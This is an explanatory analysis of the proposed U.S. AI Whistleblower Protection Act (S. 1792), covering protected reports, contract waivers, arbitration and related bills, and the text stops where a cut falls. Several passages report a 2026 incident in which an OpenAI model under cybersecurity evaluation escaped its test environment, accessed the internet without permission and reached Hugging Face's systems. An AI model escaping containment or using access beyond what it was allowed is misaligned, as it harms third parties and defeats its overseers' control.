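# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: protected reports, contract waivers and remedies

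## What the bill is, the gap it addresses and where it stands

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792 of the 119th Congress, would bar employers from punishing workers who report AI security lapses, AI-related breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger from AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone in authority at the company. A worker punished for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay through the Department of Labor and, in some cases, then in federal court. A contract could not waive these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It is not law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

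### How American whistleblower law works

Most American workers are employed "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that particular reason. Whistleblower statutes are one such exception. Each covers certain reports, called protected disclosures, and makes it unlawful to retaliate against a worker for making one by firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting them. If the statute does not cover what the worker reported or whom they told, the at-will rule usually applies and the firing is lawful, even if the report was accurate.

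*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A whistleblower claim would reach the question of OpenAI's motive only if some law protected her for raising these issues.

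Congress has passed a couple of dozen narrow whistleblower statutes for private-sector workers, but never a general one. Each covers reports about its own subject, such as airlines, nuclear plants, trucking, food or pollution. These laws often followed a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

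The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law, but it does not cover employees of private companies. State law fills part of the gap, but Sayidali and colleagues describe it as patchy, with most states protecting only reports of legal violations and New York the exception.

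### A danger that breaks no law

Before Congress took up the problem, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised it in a June 2024 open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements, of which OpenAI's exit agreements were the notorious example. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

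In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body.

The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover the employee, who works for a private company. The statutes on reactors and trucks don't cover a warning about a computer experiment, and the laws on investor fraud don't apply because nobody has lied to investors. When the employee gives the warning, nobody has broken into anything. The lab is planning a risky test, which no federal statute plainly forbids. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some safety reports, but as Sayidali and colleagues note, the risk must be catastrophic,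 meaning harm to over 50 people or losses of a billion dollars. A feared break-in at one company probably falls short.

Federal contracting law offers one other route to protection. It covers employees of federal contractors, including defence contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A lab that sells to the Pentagon may fall under these rules. But a worker would have to persuade a court that rules about public contracts cover a danger in the lab's own research, and it would be strange for the protection of a safety warning to depend on who a lab's customers are. Sayidali and colleagues call the employee's position unclear, which seems fair.

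S. 1792 would settle most of this. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, so the employee in the example would not have to name a statute that the lab had broken. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not read it to require employees to wait for a catastrophe.

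### What Sarbanes-Oxley already covers

Some AI workers already have federal protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The 2002 law covers employees of companies with publicly traded securities and of subsidiaries included in those companies' consolidated accounts. In 2014 the Supreme Court read it to cover employees of a public company's private contractors too. The law protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, and of violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

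Google DeepMind's staff have had Sarbanes-Oxley protection through Alphabet, its listed parent. Staff at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gained it when the company went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported. If Anthropic now fired an employee for reporting a belief that it was misleading investors about safety, for example by describing tests it never ran, the employee would have a claim under the law.

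If an employee thinks a model is dangerous but the company has described the danger accurately to investors, there is no fraud to report, and so no protection. Perversely, the more frankly a company's filings warn of a risk, the weaker the position of an employee who complains about it. Dodd-Frank does not help, because although it covers employees of unlisted companies too, it protects only people who report securities violations to the SEC. A stock market listing therefore gives AI workers good protection for reporting that their company misled shareholders, but adds none for reporting danger to everybody else.

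### Sponsors and supporters

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with Republican cosponsors Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic cosponsors Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both of California, lead the House companion, H.R. 3460. In June 2025, 22 groups signed a letter supporting the legislation.

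The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), a natural choice for a bill about employment. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted at the time that Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary. He therefore could not schedule the bill himself, which may have hurt its chances. In April 2026, the unofficial tracker on congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed the bill's last progress as its introduction, almost eleven months earlier.

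### The defence bill amendment

Grassley and Coons then tried to advance their proposal through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Members like to attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress reliably passes it. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment, SA 6115, to S. 4784, the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027, and records that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table".

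An order for a newly submitted amendment to lie on the table means only that senators have filed it and that it waits for someone to call it up. The Senate had not adopted it. A motion to table is different, because it kills a proposal. Filing an amendment is easy. The same day's list has more than 500 amendments to the same bill, and most amendments to a defence bill never get their own vote.

Sayidali and colleagues call the NDAA amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792, and think the NDAA gives the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also write that the NDAA version goes further by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. "Nearly identical" is the better description, because the 2025 U.S. Senate text already includes current and former independent contractors as covered individuals and already provides for reinstatement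 and double back pay. By their account, the two texts also share the test of a substantial and specific danger.

### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

The other legislative vehicle is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a much larger bipartisan text dated 2 June that covers frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its section 113 copies much of S. 1792 word for word, but not the part that matters most in the Hugging Face example.

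| | S. 1792 | Section 113 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Employees and independent contractors, including retaliation after the job ends |
| Breaches of federal law involving AI | Yes | Yes |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes: public safety, public health, national security | Only, perhaps, through a cross-reference to civil service law |
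| Security lapses that could let advanced AI leak | Yes | No separate category |
| Relief | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal costs | The same |
| Contracts that waive these rights | No effect | The same |
| State AI laws | No provision | Elsewhere in the draft, a three-year override of some of them |

It is unclear whether Section 113 of the draft protects an AI lab employee who reports a danger that doesn't involve a breach of federal law. The section defines an "AI violation" only as such a breach, but it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the civil service whistleblower law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. On a broad reading, this cross-reference extends that paragraph's list of subjects to private workers, so a lab employee could report such a danger, though not one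 to national security alone, which isn't on the list. On a narrow reading, lab employees gain nothing from it because the paragraph protects only disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs.

Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, which favours the generous reading. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 113 as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law", and does not mention danger. A worker would be unwise to risk their career by relying on the cross-reference, though one more line in the definition would remove the doubt.

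The draft partly makes up for this by creating new federal duties. Section 111 would require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and securing their model weights (the files that make up a trained model). A lab that ignored its framework would break federal law, and an employee could report that under section 113. If OpenAI had promised a certain kind of containment for dangerous tests in its framework, the employee in the example might have had a case. But each company would write its own framework, and a vague one would leave little to report. Section 111 would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

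Section 121 would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, also for three years. It would not affect laws of general application, common law remedies, or laws on how people use or deploy AI. New York's whistleblower statute would probably survive because it applies to employers generally. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 seem much more likely to be overridden because they single out frontier developers. A California worker could therefore lose a state right to report catastrophic danger and gain a federal right that may not cover reports of danger.

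Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the override. For anyone who mainly wants whistleblower protection, S. 1792 or the NDAA amendment seems clearly better, because the danger test is explicit and the Senate bill leaves state law alone.

Part of the draft is now in a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, July 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September and wanted new language in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

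### Where things stand in December 2026

S. 1792 itself has no recorded committee vote, and its prospects in this Congress rest mostly on the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October. They used the text passed by the full House but only the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet finished its own. The House Armed Services Committee's undated *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill, H.R. 8800, but no compromise text. Neither source shows whether the final NDAA will include the whistleblower language. The Senate could still adopt the amendment on the floor, or the negotiators who reconcile the two versions could add the language themselves.

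S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, is easily confused with S. 1792 but has got further. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in May, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), and Newsroom America reported it on the House floor list for 30 November. It deals with reprisals that a federal employee orders against federal contractors' staff, and would not create the AI protections in S. 1792.

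S. 1792 and its House companion will each lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any unadopted amendment lapses with the bill it was meant to amend. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill would get a new number, need its cosponsors to sign on again, and start over in committee.

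## Which reports are protected, and who may make them

Whether S. 1792 would protect a report depends on who makes it, what it is about, what the worker believes and whom they tell. The worker has to satisfy all four tests.

### Who may report

The bill protects employees and contractors, whom it calls "covered individuals". The term includes former workers because a company can still hurt someone who has left, for instance by blacklisting them. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual "any compensation" for work, so a freelance tester whom a lab pays for a week's work qualifies for protection. The employer can be any size and need not develop AI.

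The biggest gap concerns outside evaluators, who often test a developer's models before release. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), that these evaluators may see a lab report its test results selectively or mislead a regulator. But they often work under an unpaid partnership between the lab and their own organisation. Because the lab neither employs nor pays them, they aren't covered individuals in relation to it on a plain reading. Even if the lab paid their organisation, it still wouldn't be paying the evaluators themselves.

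The bill would give some protection to an evaluator who works for an organisation other than the lab. Her employer couldn't fire her for telling a regulator about the lab, but the lab might still be able to cut off her access or ask for her removal from the project. The bill protects internal reports only when they go to people at the worker's own employer, so it wouldn't cover a warning to the lab's safety team, which is the obvious place to start.

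Her lawyer could argue that the retaliation ban applies to any "employer" and any "covered individual", without requiring that one employ the other. The clause on internal reports, by contrast, refers to "the employer of the covered individual". The argument is decent, but few people would want to risk their career to test it in court. Gitau and colleagues would instead extend the bill to anyone a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

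### Security lapses that expose advanced AI

An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", by theft or other means. The definition covers accidental leaks as well as spying. It applies even if nothing has been stolen, and regardless of how well the company handled the lapse. This is probably the easiest category to use for a worker whose concern fits it.

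The word "emerging" limits this category. The technology must match or exceed, in "performance, complexity, or autonomy", what people generally consider state-of-the-art at the time of the lapse. A lab might guard its newest model carefully but leave a two-year-old one on a badly secured server. If the old model is now well behind the state of the art, a report about that server probably falls outside this category, even if someone could still use the model to do harm.

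A worker could get around this in some cases. A model that has fallen behind on performance might still be comparable in complexity or autonomy. The same weakness may also expose newer models. Because the test applies at the time of the lapse, a worker could report today that the lab left its best model exposed two years ago. If none of these arguments works, the worker could argue that theft of the old model would endanger national security, and rely on the bill's separate protection for reports of danger.

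*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) takes this category to cover the theft of both model weights and "algorithmic secrets". Weights seem to be covered, since they are part of a piece of software. Training methods are a less certain case. The bill defines emerging technology as an "artificial system", which means a data system, software, application, tool or utility that uses AI, and a document explaining how to train a better model isn't clearly any of these.

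### Breaches of federal law

An "AI violation" includes any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This would cover people well outside AI labs, such as a bank employee who reports that a credit model illegally discriminates by race, or a hospital clerk who reports that the hospital is using an AI billing tool to defraud Medicare. The violation doesn't have to be serious. Read literally, "committed during" would even cover a report that a lab underpays its data labellers in breach of federal wage law, though the underpayment has nothing to do with AI.

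The bill's definition of AI does little to narrow its protections. It lists five overlapping descriptions, ranging from systems that learn from data to "a set of techniques, including machine learning". The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation, but only from the term "artificial system". The description based on techniques doesn't use that term, so the exclusion may have little effect.

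Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". It suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope, which could cover every employer that uses AI. The firm is right about the scope, but it isn't obvious why a bank employee who reports illegal lending should lose protection because the bank isn't a technology company. The objection about subjectivity is also weak, because the worker must reasonably believe that someone broke a federal law.

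This part of the definition does not cover violations of state law, so it does not protect a researcher who reports that a lab is breaking California's AI safety rules. Gitau and colleagues want to add state laws on AI because California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have acted faster than Congress.

Under the current text, a worker who reports that a company broke its own safety rules would, to be protected, need to show that the violation also involved a breach of federal law, a security vulnerability or an unaddressed danger. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would protect reports of broken internal rules on their own, and gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

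### Dangers that break no law

The other kind of AI violation is a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security. The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the federal employees' Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers public health and safety, and adds national security.

The leading case on the phrase is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, decided in 2008 by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employment cases. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.

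Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway with too few officers on patrol. In 2010 the same court held that her warning about traffic safety met the standard. Car accidents are serious but not catastrophic, so the case supports Sayidali and colleagues' view that workers needn't wait for a catastrophe.

In AI, the standard would cover an engineer whose tests show that a model due for release next month can plan attacks on power grids, but not an employee with only a general fear that AI will escape human control in twenty years. Bullock and Arnold likewise think the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

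The hard cases are in between. If a worker thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, the severity of the harm favors protecting the report under the court's factors, but its low probability weighs against protection. A case about traffic patrols offers little guidance on how a judge would balance the two.

### What the worker has to believe

The bill protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI security vulnerability or AI violation, even if the worker is mistaken. It doesn't define the phrase, but Sarbanes-Oxley uses similar wording, and courts applying that law generally ask whether the worker sincerely held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training and knowledge could have shared it.

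Luskin describes the requirement as good faith, which is slightly too generous to the worker because an honest belief with no reasonable basis would fail. Fisher Phillips notes that deliberately false reports would get no protection, which follows from the same test.

### The dispute over "appropriately respond"

Under the bill, failing to respond appropriately to a danger is an AI violation, but the danger alone is not. Gitau and colleagues call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle the meaning. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no protection.

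This somewhat overstates the burden. Under the reasonable-belief test, the worker would only have to prove that it was reasonable to think the response inadequate, not that it was inadequate. A cosmetic response wouldn't defeat a claim if a competent engineer could see that it was cosmetic.

Bullock and Arnold give a useful hypothetical, though they don't use it to discuss this wording. A lab finds that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the lab adds safeguards that its employees believe are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. The lab has in a sense responded to the danger, but an employee who had seen someone defeat the safeguards would have good grounds for calling the response inadequate. Bullock and Arnold consider the protection for danger reports the bill's most important feature,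 and they don't treat the words about the employer's response as a flaw.

Still, the objection is basically right, and it is strongest for early warnings. Suppose an engineer discovers a danger on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday and loses her job on Wednesday. The company hadn't yet had a chance to respond when she made the report, so it is hard to say what failure she could reasonably have believed in. Her lawyer could argue that she was reporting a failure she saw coming, since the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board accepted reports of likely future violations under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). That argument might work if she had reason to think her managers would ignore her, but it is weaker if she trusted them. This result is perverse, because workers who trust their managers and raise problems early are the ones a safety law should most encourage.

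Deleting the phrase would fix this, and the substantial and specific danger test would still screen out weak complaints. Employers would lose a defence, and they might reasonably object that a worker could claim protection for reporting a danger the company was already handling well. But the company would only be barred from punishing the worker for the report, and could still reject the worker's advice.

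### Who may receive the report

A worker could report to the "appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or any congressional committee. They could also report within the company to a supervisor, or to anyone else working there who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or deal with the problem, but they would not have to report internally first. The bill would also protect workers who start, testify in or assist official investigations related to their information.

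It is unclear whether state agencies count, but they probably do. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state regulators and state attorneys general, which implies that the current list excludes them, and Luskin describes the agencies as federal. But the bill says "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", while the matching clause in Sarbanes-Oxley says "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The two lists are otherwise so similar that the drafters almost certainly worked from the older law, and courts usually assume that Congress drops a word deliberately. In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" normally means the federal one, but a state attorney general's office is also a law enforcement agency.

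Even then, the bill would protect a worker who told California's attorney general about a breach of federal law or an unaddressed danger but, oddly, not one who told the same office that a lab had broken only a California statute. The bill also might not protect reports to government bodies that test models or write voluntary standards, since those bodies don't regulate or enforce anything.

The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists, independent researchers or the general public. Bullock and Arnold think this helps to answer employers' legitimate concern that disgruntled staff could use a broad law as cover for handing trade secrets to competitors. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it wouldn't excuse someone who broke the law to report.

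Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information if official or internal reports had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Chambers gave her warning to a newspaper, so they aren't quite right to call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law. S. 1792 wouldn't have protected her interview if she had worked for an AI lab.

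### Refusing orders and helping colleagues

Federal employees are protected when they refuse an order that would require them to break the law, or when they lawfully help a colleague exercise whistleblower rights. S. 1792 does not explicitly include either protection, and Gitau and colleagues would add both.

A worker who refuses an order will usually explain why. The bill protects that explanation if it goes to a supervisor and describes an AI violation. The employer could still claim that it fired the worker for the refusal alone, and the case would then be about the employer's motive. The proposed amendment covers only orders that the worker reasonably believes would break federal law or an AI-related state law, so an engineer who refused to run a dangerous but lawful experiment would still be unprotected.

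### How California's SB 53 compares

SB 53 covers fewer people and fewer dangers than S. 1792, which would protect any employee or contractor, whatever their job. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a problem, may therefore have no protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

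Under California's SB 53, the danger must also reach the catastrophic threshold in a single incident, whereas S. 1792 sets no numerical threshold. But SB 53 is better in one respect, because a worker who reports a qualifying danger doesn't also have to judge the company's response. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself.

### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

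The Hugging Face incident shows how these tests would work together. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, though the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models were its own and that it had reduced some of their safeguards for a test.

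OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, security staff fixed known weaknesses and the company resumed its cyber evaluations, but the leaders handling that response didn't grasp the wider containment problem. Within days, agents had found new ways onto the internet.

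Suppose an engineer saw the May activity. After the July repairs, she tells the head of security that the fixes don't solve the problem and that a model could break into another company during the next evaluation. When he dismisses her concern, she writes to a Senate committee, and the lab fires her for it.

She qualifies because she is an employee. Both recipients are also on the list, because the head of security has authority to act and the list includes any committee of Congress.

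It is less clear whether the bill protects the subject of her report. A weakness is a security vulnerability under the bill only if it could let a person acquire the technology, so a model's escape doesn't qualify. She could still rely on that category if she reasonably believed that an intruder could use the same weaknesses to steal the unreleased model, which should easily count as state-of-the-art because it is more capable than the lab's public models. Nobody has yet broken into Hugging Face, so she would struggle to identify a breach of federal law.

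The remaining basis for her report is danger to public safety. In April, a warning that some future model might escape could have looked speculative. By July she has seen agents get past their restrictions, and the lab is about to test their hacking skills again, so the harm is plausible and near. The lab might argue that a break-in at one technology company threatens property, not public safety. Her best reply is that a model loose on the internet might break into more than one company, and that she couldn't have known in advance which systems it would reach.

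The lab would then argue that its repairs were an appropriate response. The disputed wording could hurt her here, because the security team did fix real problems. But she knew about the unauthorised internet access in May and had a concrete reason to think the repairs had missed something. She would probably win on this point, though perhaps only after an expensive argument about what a reasonable engineer would have thought in early July. If she had reported in May, before the lab had done anything, her case would be less certain.

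Her claim could also fail because of whom she told. If she had skipped the committee and warned Hugging Face directly so that it could protect itself, the bill would not have protected her warning, because Hugging Face is neither her employer nor a government agency.

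## Contracts that silence workers and the ban on waivers

A worker whose report meets all the bill's tests may have signed a contract that forbids the report or waives the right to sue. The sponsors cite such contracts as a reason for the bill. Senator Coons's office, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) discourage staff from reporting to the government, including Congress.

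### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, even though he risked losing his vested equity (the stake in the company he had already earned), which Sayidali and colleagues valued at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI (2024) set out its terms for departing staff in an exit letter and a "general release". The letter gave staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, but the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days. The release banned disparaging statements indefinitely and required staff to keep its terms secret. Anyone who broke it could lose their equity and owe OpenAI's legal fees. Staff who signed also gave up any whistleblowing claims they already had and agreed to take disputes to private arbitration.

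The release allowed former staff to give information to state and federal agencies, but they had to give up any money they might recover from OpenAI as a result. The exception also didn't mention Congress, which isn't an agency.

Vox published the story in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Gizmodo pointed to Vox's report that Altman had signed some of the documents containing such provisions.

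OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the promise was mutual. Their duties of confidentiality remained, and a later TIME profile noted that confidentiality agreements still bound Kokotajlo.

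Kokotajlo also signed June's open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to stop using vested equity to punish it. They also wanted a way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation anonymously, and protection for those who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

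OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* that Senator Grassley's office had obtained their follow-up letter of 1 July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and whether the SEC had investigated the company. He also asked how many employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Grassley introduced S. 1792 about nine months later.

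### What "waived or altered" covers

Under section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate text, no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" could waive or alter the bill's rights and remedies, nor could any condition of work as an independent contractor.

A worker waives a right by giving it up entirely. The ban on rights being "altered" would also cover a contract that left the worker with a weaker claim, for example by cutting the time limit for suing to 30 days or capping damages. Because the clause protects "remedies" too, a company couldn't copy OpenAI's release by letting workers complain to an agency about retaliation while making them give up any compensation.

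The list of documents is broad enough to cover offer letters, staff handbooks and severance deals. The employer doesn't have to be a party to the contract. For example, OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a release under the terms of their equity grants, which came from separate companies, and "any contract" would cover those grants too.

The clause wouldn't have solved Kokotajlo's main problem, however. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and S. 1792 protects only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. The bill would stop a lab from taking away a worker's equity because she had reported a danger to Congress, but not from making departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to talk to a newspaper.

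### Arbitration

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury, usually in a hearing closed to the public. OpenAI's release required arbitration in San Francisco, with each side paying half the cost.

Congress has to expressly ban agreements to arbitrate whistleblower claims because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable like other contracts. The Supreme Court applies that law to claims under other federal statutes unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and a general ban on waivers isn't clear enough. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), customers sued under a credit repair law that voided any waiver of their rights. The Court still enforced their arbitration agreement, because the law didn't address arbitration and an arbitrator could apply the same protections.

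Section 3(c) would bar contracts from requiring a worker to go through arbitration, mediation or any similar process "prior to seeking relief" under the bill.

Congress added a similar clause to Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010. It covers waivers but not alterations, and it doesn't mention mediation. Unlike S. 1792, it also invalidates any agreement made before a dispute that requires arbitration of a claim under that section.

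An employer might use the omission to argue that "prior to seeking relief" bans only contracts that make a worker arbitrate first, so that once she has sued, the company can still ask the judge to send the case to arbitration. This argument should fail because the bill gives both sides a right to a jury trial in court, and a contract that replaced the jury with an arbitrator would alter that right. But the Supreme Court has enforced arbitration agreements so readily that the drafters would be wise to copy the second sentence too.

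### Old agreements and settlements

Many AI workers have already signed arbitration agreements, and S. 1792 doesn't specify whether it would apply to those agreements. If a lab fired someone before the bill became law, she would almost certainly have no claim under it, because courts presume that new liabilities apply only to later conduct.

It is less clear whether the bill would protect a worker who signed an arbitration agreement in 2024 and loses her job after enactment. The better reading is that it would, because it covers "any contract" and the retaliation happens after the bill becomes law. But judges disagreed about whether the 2010 ban in Sarbanes-Oxley affected older agreements. In *Pezza v. Investors Capital* (2011), a Massachusetts judge decided that it did, while a Nevada judge decided the opposite in *Henderson v. Masco Framing* (2011). Congress could settle the question by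 adding a sentence like the one in its 2022 law on arbitration of sexual harassment claims, which applies to any dispute that arose after that law was enacted.

Read literally, a ban on waiving rights by "any agreement" would also stop a worker from settling a claim she already has. That would hurt workers badly, because most successful complaints end in settlement. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows that settlements made up 868 of the 891 favourable outcomes for workers in OSHA's retaliation cases in fiscal 2023.

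Congress can't have intended the ban on waivers to prevent all settlements, because the AIR21 procedure that the bill borrows allows the worker, the employer and the Secretary of Labor to settle a complaint. It is less clear whether a worker can waive claims in a private severance deal signed before anyone complains to the Department of Labor. In *Taylor v. Progress Energy* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a similar ban in the family leave rules prevented workers from releasing even past claims without approval from a court or the department. The department then rewrote the rule to allow workers to release past claims without that approval.

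A cautious employer would therefore settle through the Department of Labor. That would also help keep the worker free to report other problems, since GAO found that OSHA won't approve a settlement that restricts future reports to the government.

### When the contract forbids the report itself

The bill is less clear about nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). It would protect workers from retaliation, and section 3(c) would stop them from signing that protection away. But no clause voids NDAs or gives workers a separate right to disclose confidential information.

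Gitau and colleagues nonetheless read section 3(c) as preventing an employer from enforcing an NDA against a worker who has made a protected disclosure. This reading is clearly right if the employer enforces the NDA by firing her, because a contract that allowed the firing would waive the bill's main protection. The employer might reply that the bill protects only a "lawful act", and that breaking a contract isn't lawful. A court would probably reject that argument, since otherwise any company could escape the law by writing a broad enough NDA.

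In remarks published by his office, Senator Grassley said the bill "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements", though he also objected to agreements that stop people from bringing wrongdoing to Congress. These statements are consistent if NDAs would still protect company secrets from competitors and the press, but employers couldn't use them to punish protected reports.

Companies can also retaliate against former employees. For example, an engineer might leave a lab and give a Senate committee internal test results showing that a model due for release can plan attacks on power grids. The lab might then sue her for breaking her NDA.

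She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, since the bill bans harassment and covers former workers. But the ban concerns "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", which may not cover a lawsuit. Employers are also protected by the constitutional right to petition the courts, which the Supreme Court relied on in *BE&K Construction v. NLRB* (2002) when it limited the federal labour board's power to punish employers for reasonably based lawsuits.

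The engineer could also argue that enforcing the contract would conflict with public policy. Courts often refuse to enforce contracts on that ground, and S. 1792 would make it easier to show that public policy favours her report. She would probably win, but the bill gives her no immunity that would get the case dismissed at the start. The cost of defending it might deter other engineers from reporting.

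### Immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal.

The immunity may not help the engineer, because she is reporting a danger and releasing the model may not break any law. It is therefore weakest for the reports that S. 1792 would do most to protect.

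It also applies to trade secret law and doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. OpenAI's release covered company policies, staffing and "philosophies". A lab with a similar contract could sue over a leaked memo on safety staffing without claiming that the memo was a trade secret.

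Congress could fix both problems by adding that nobody is liable under contract or trade secret law for a disclosure that S. 1792 protects.

### Stopping the contracts before anyone reports

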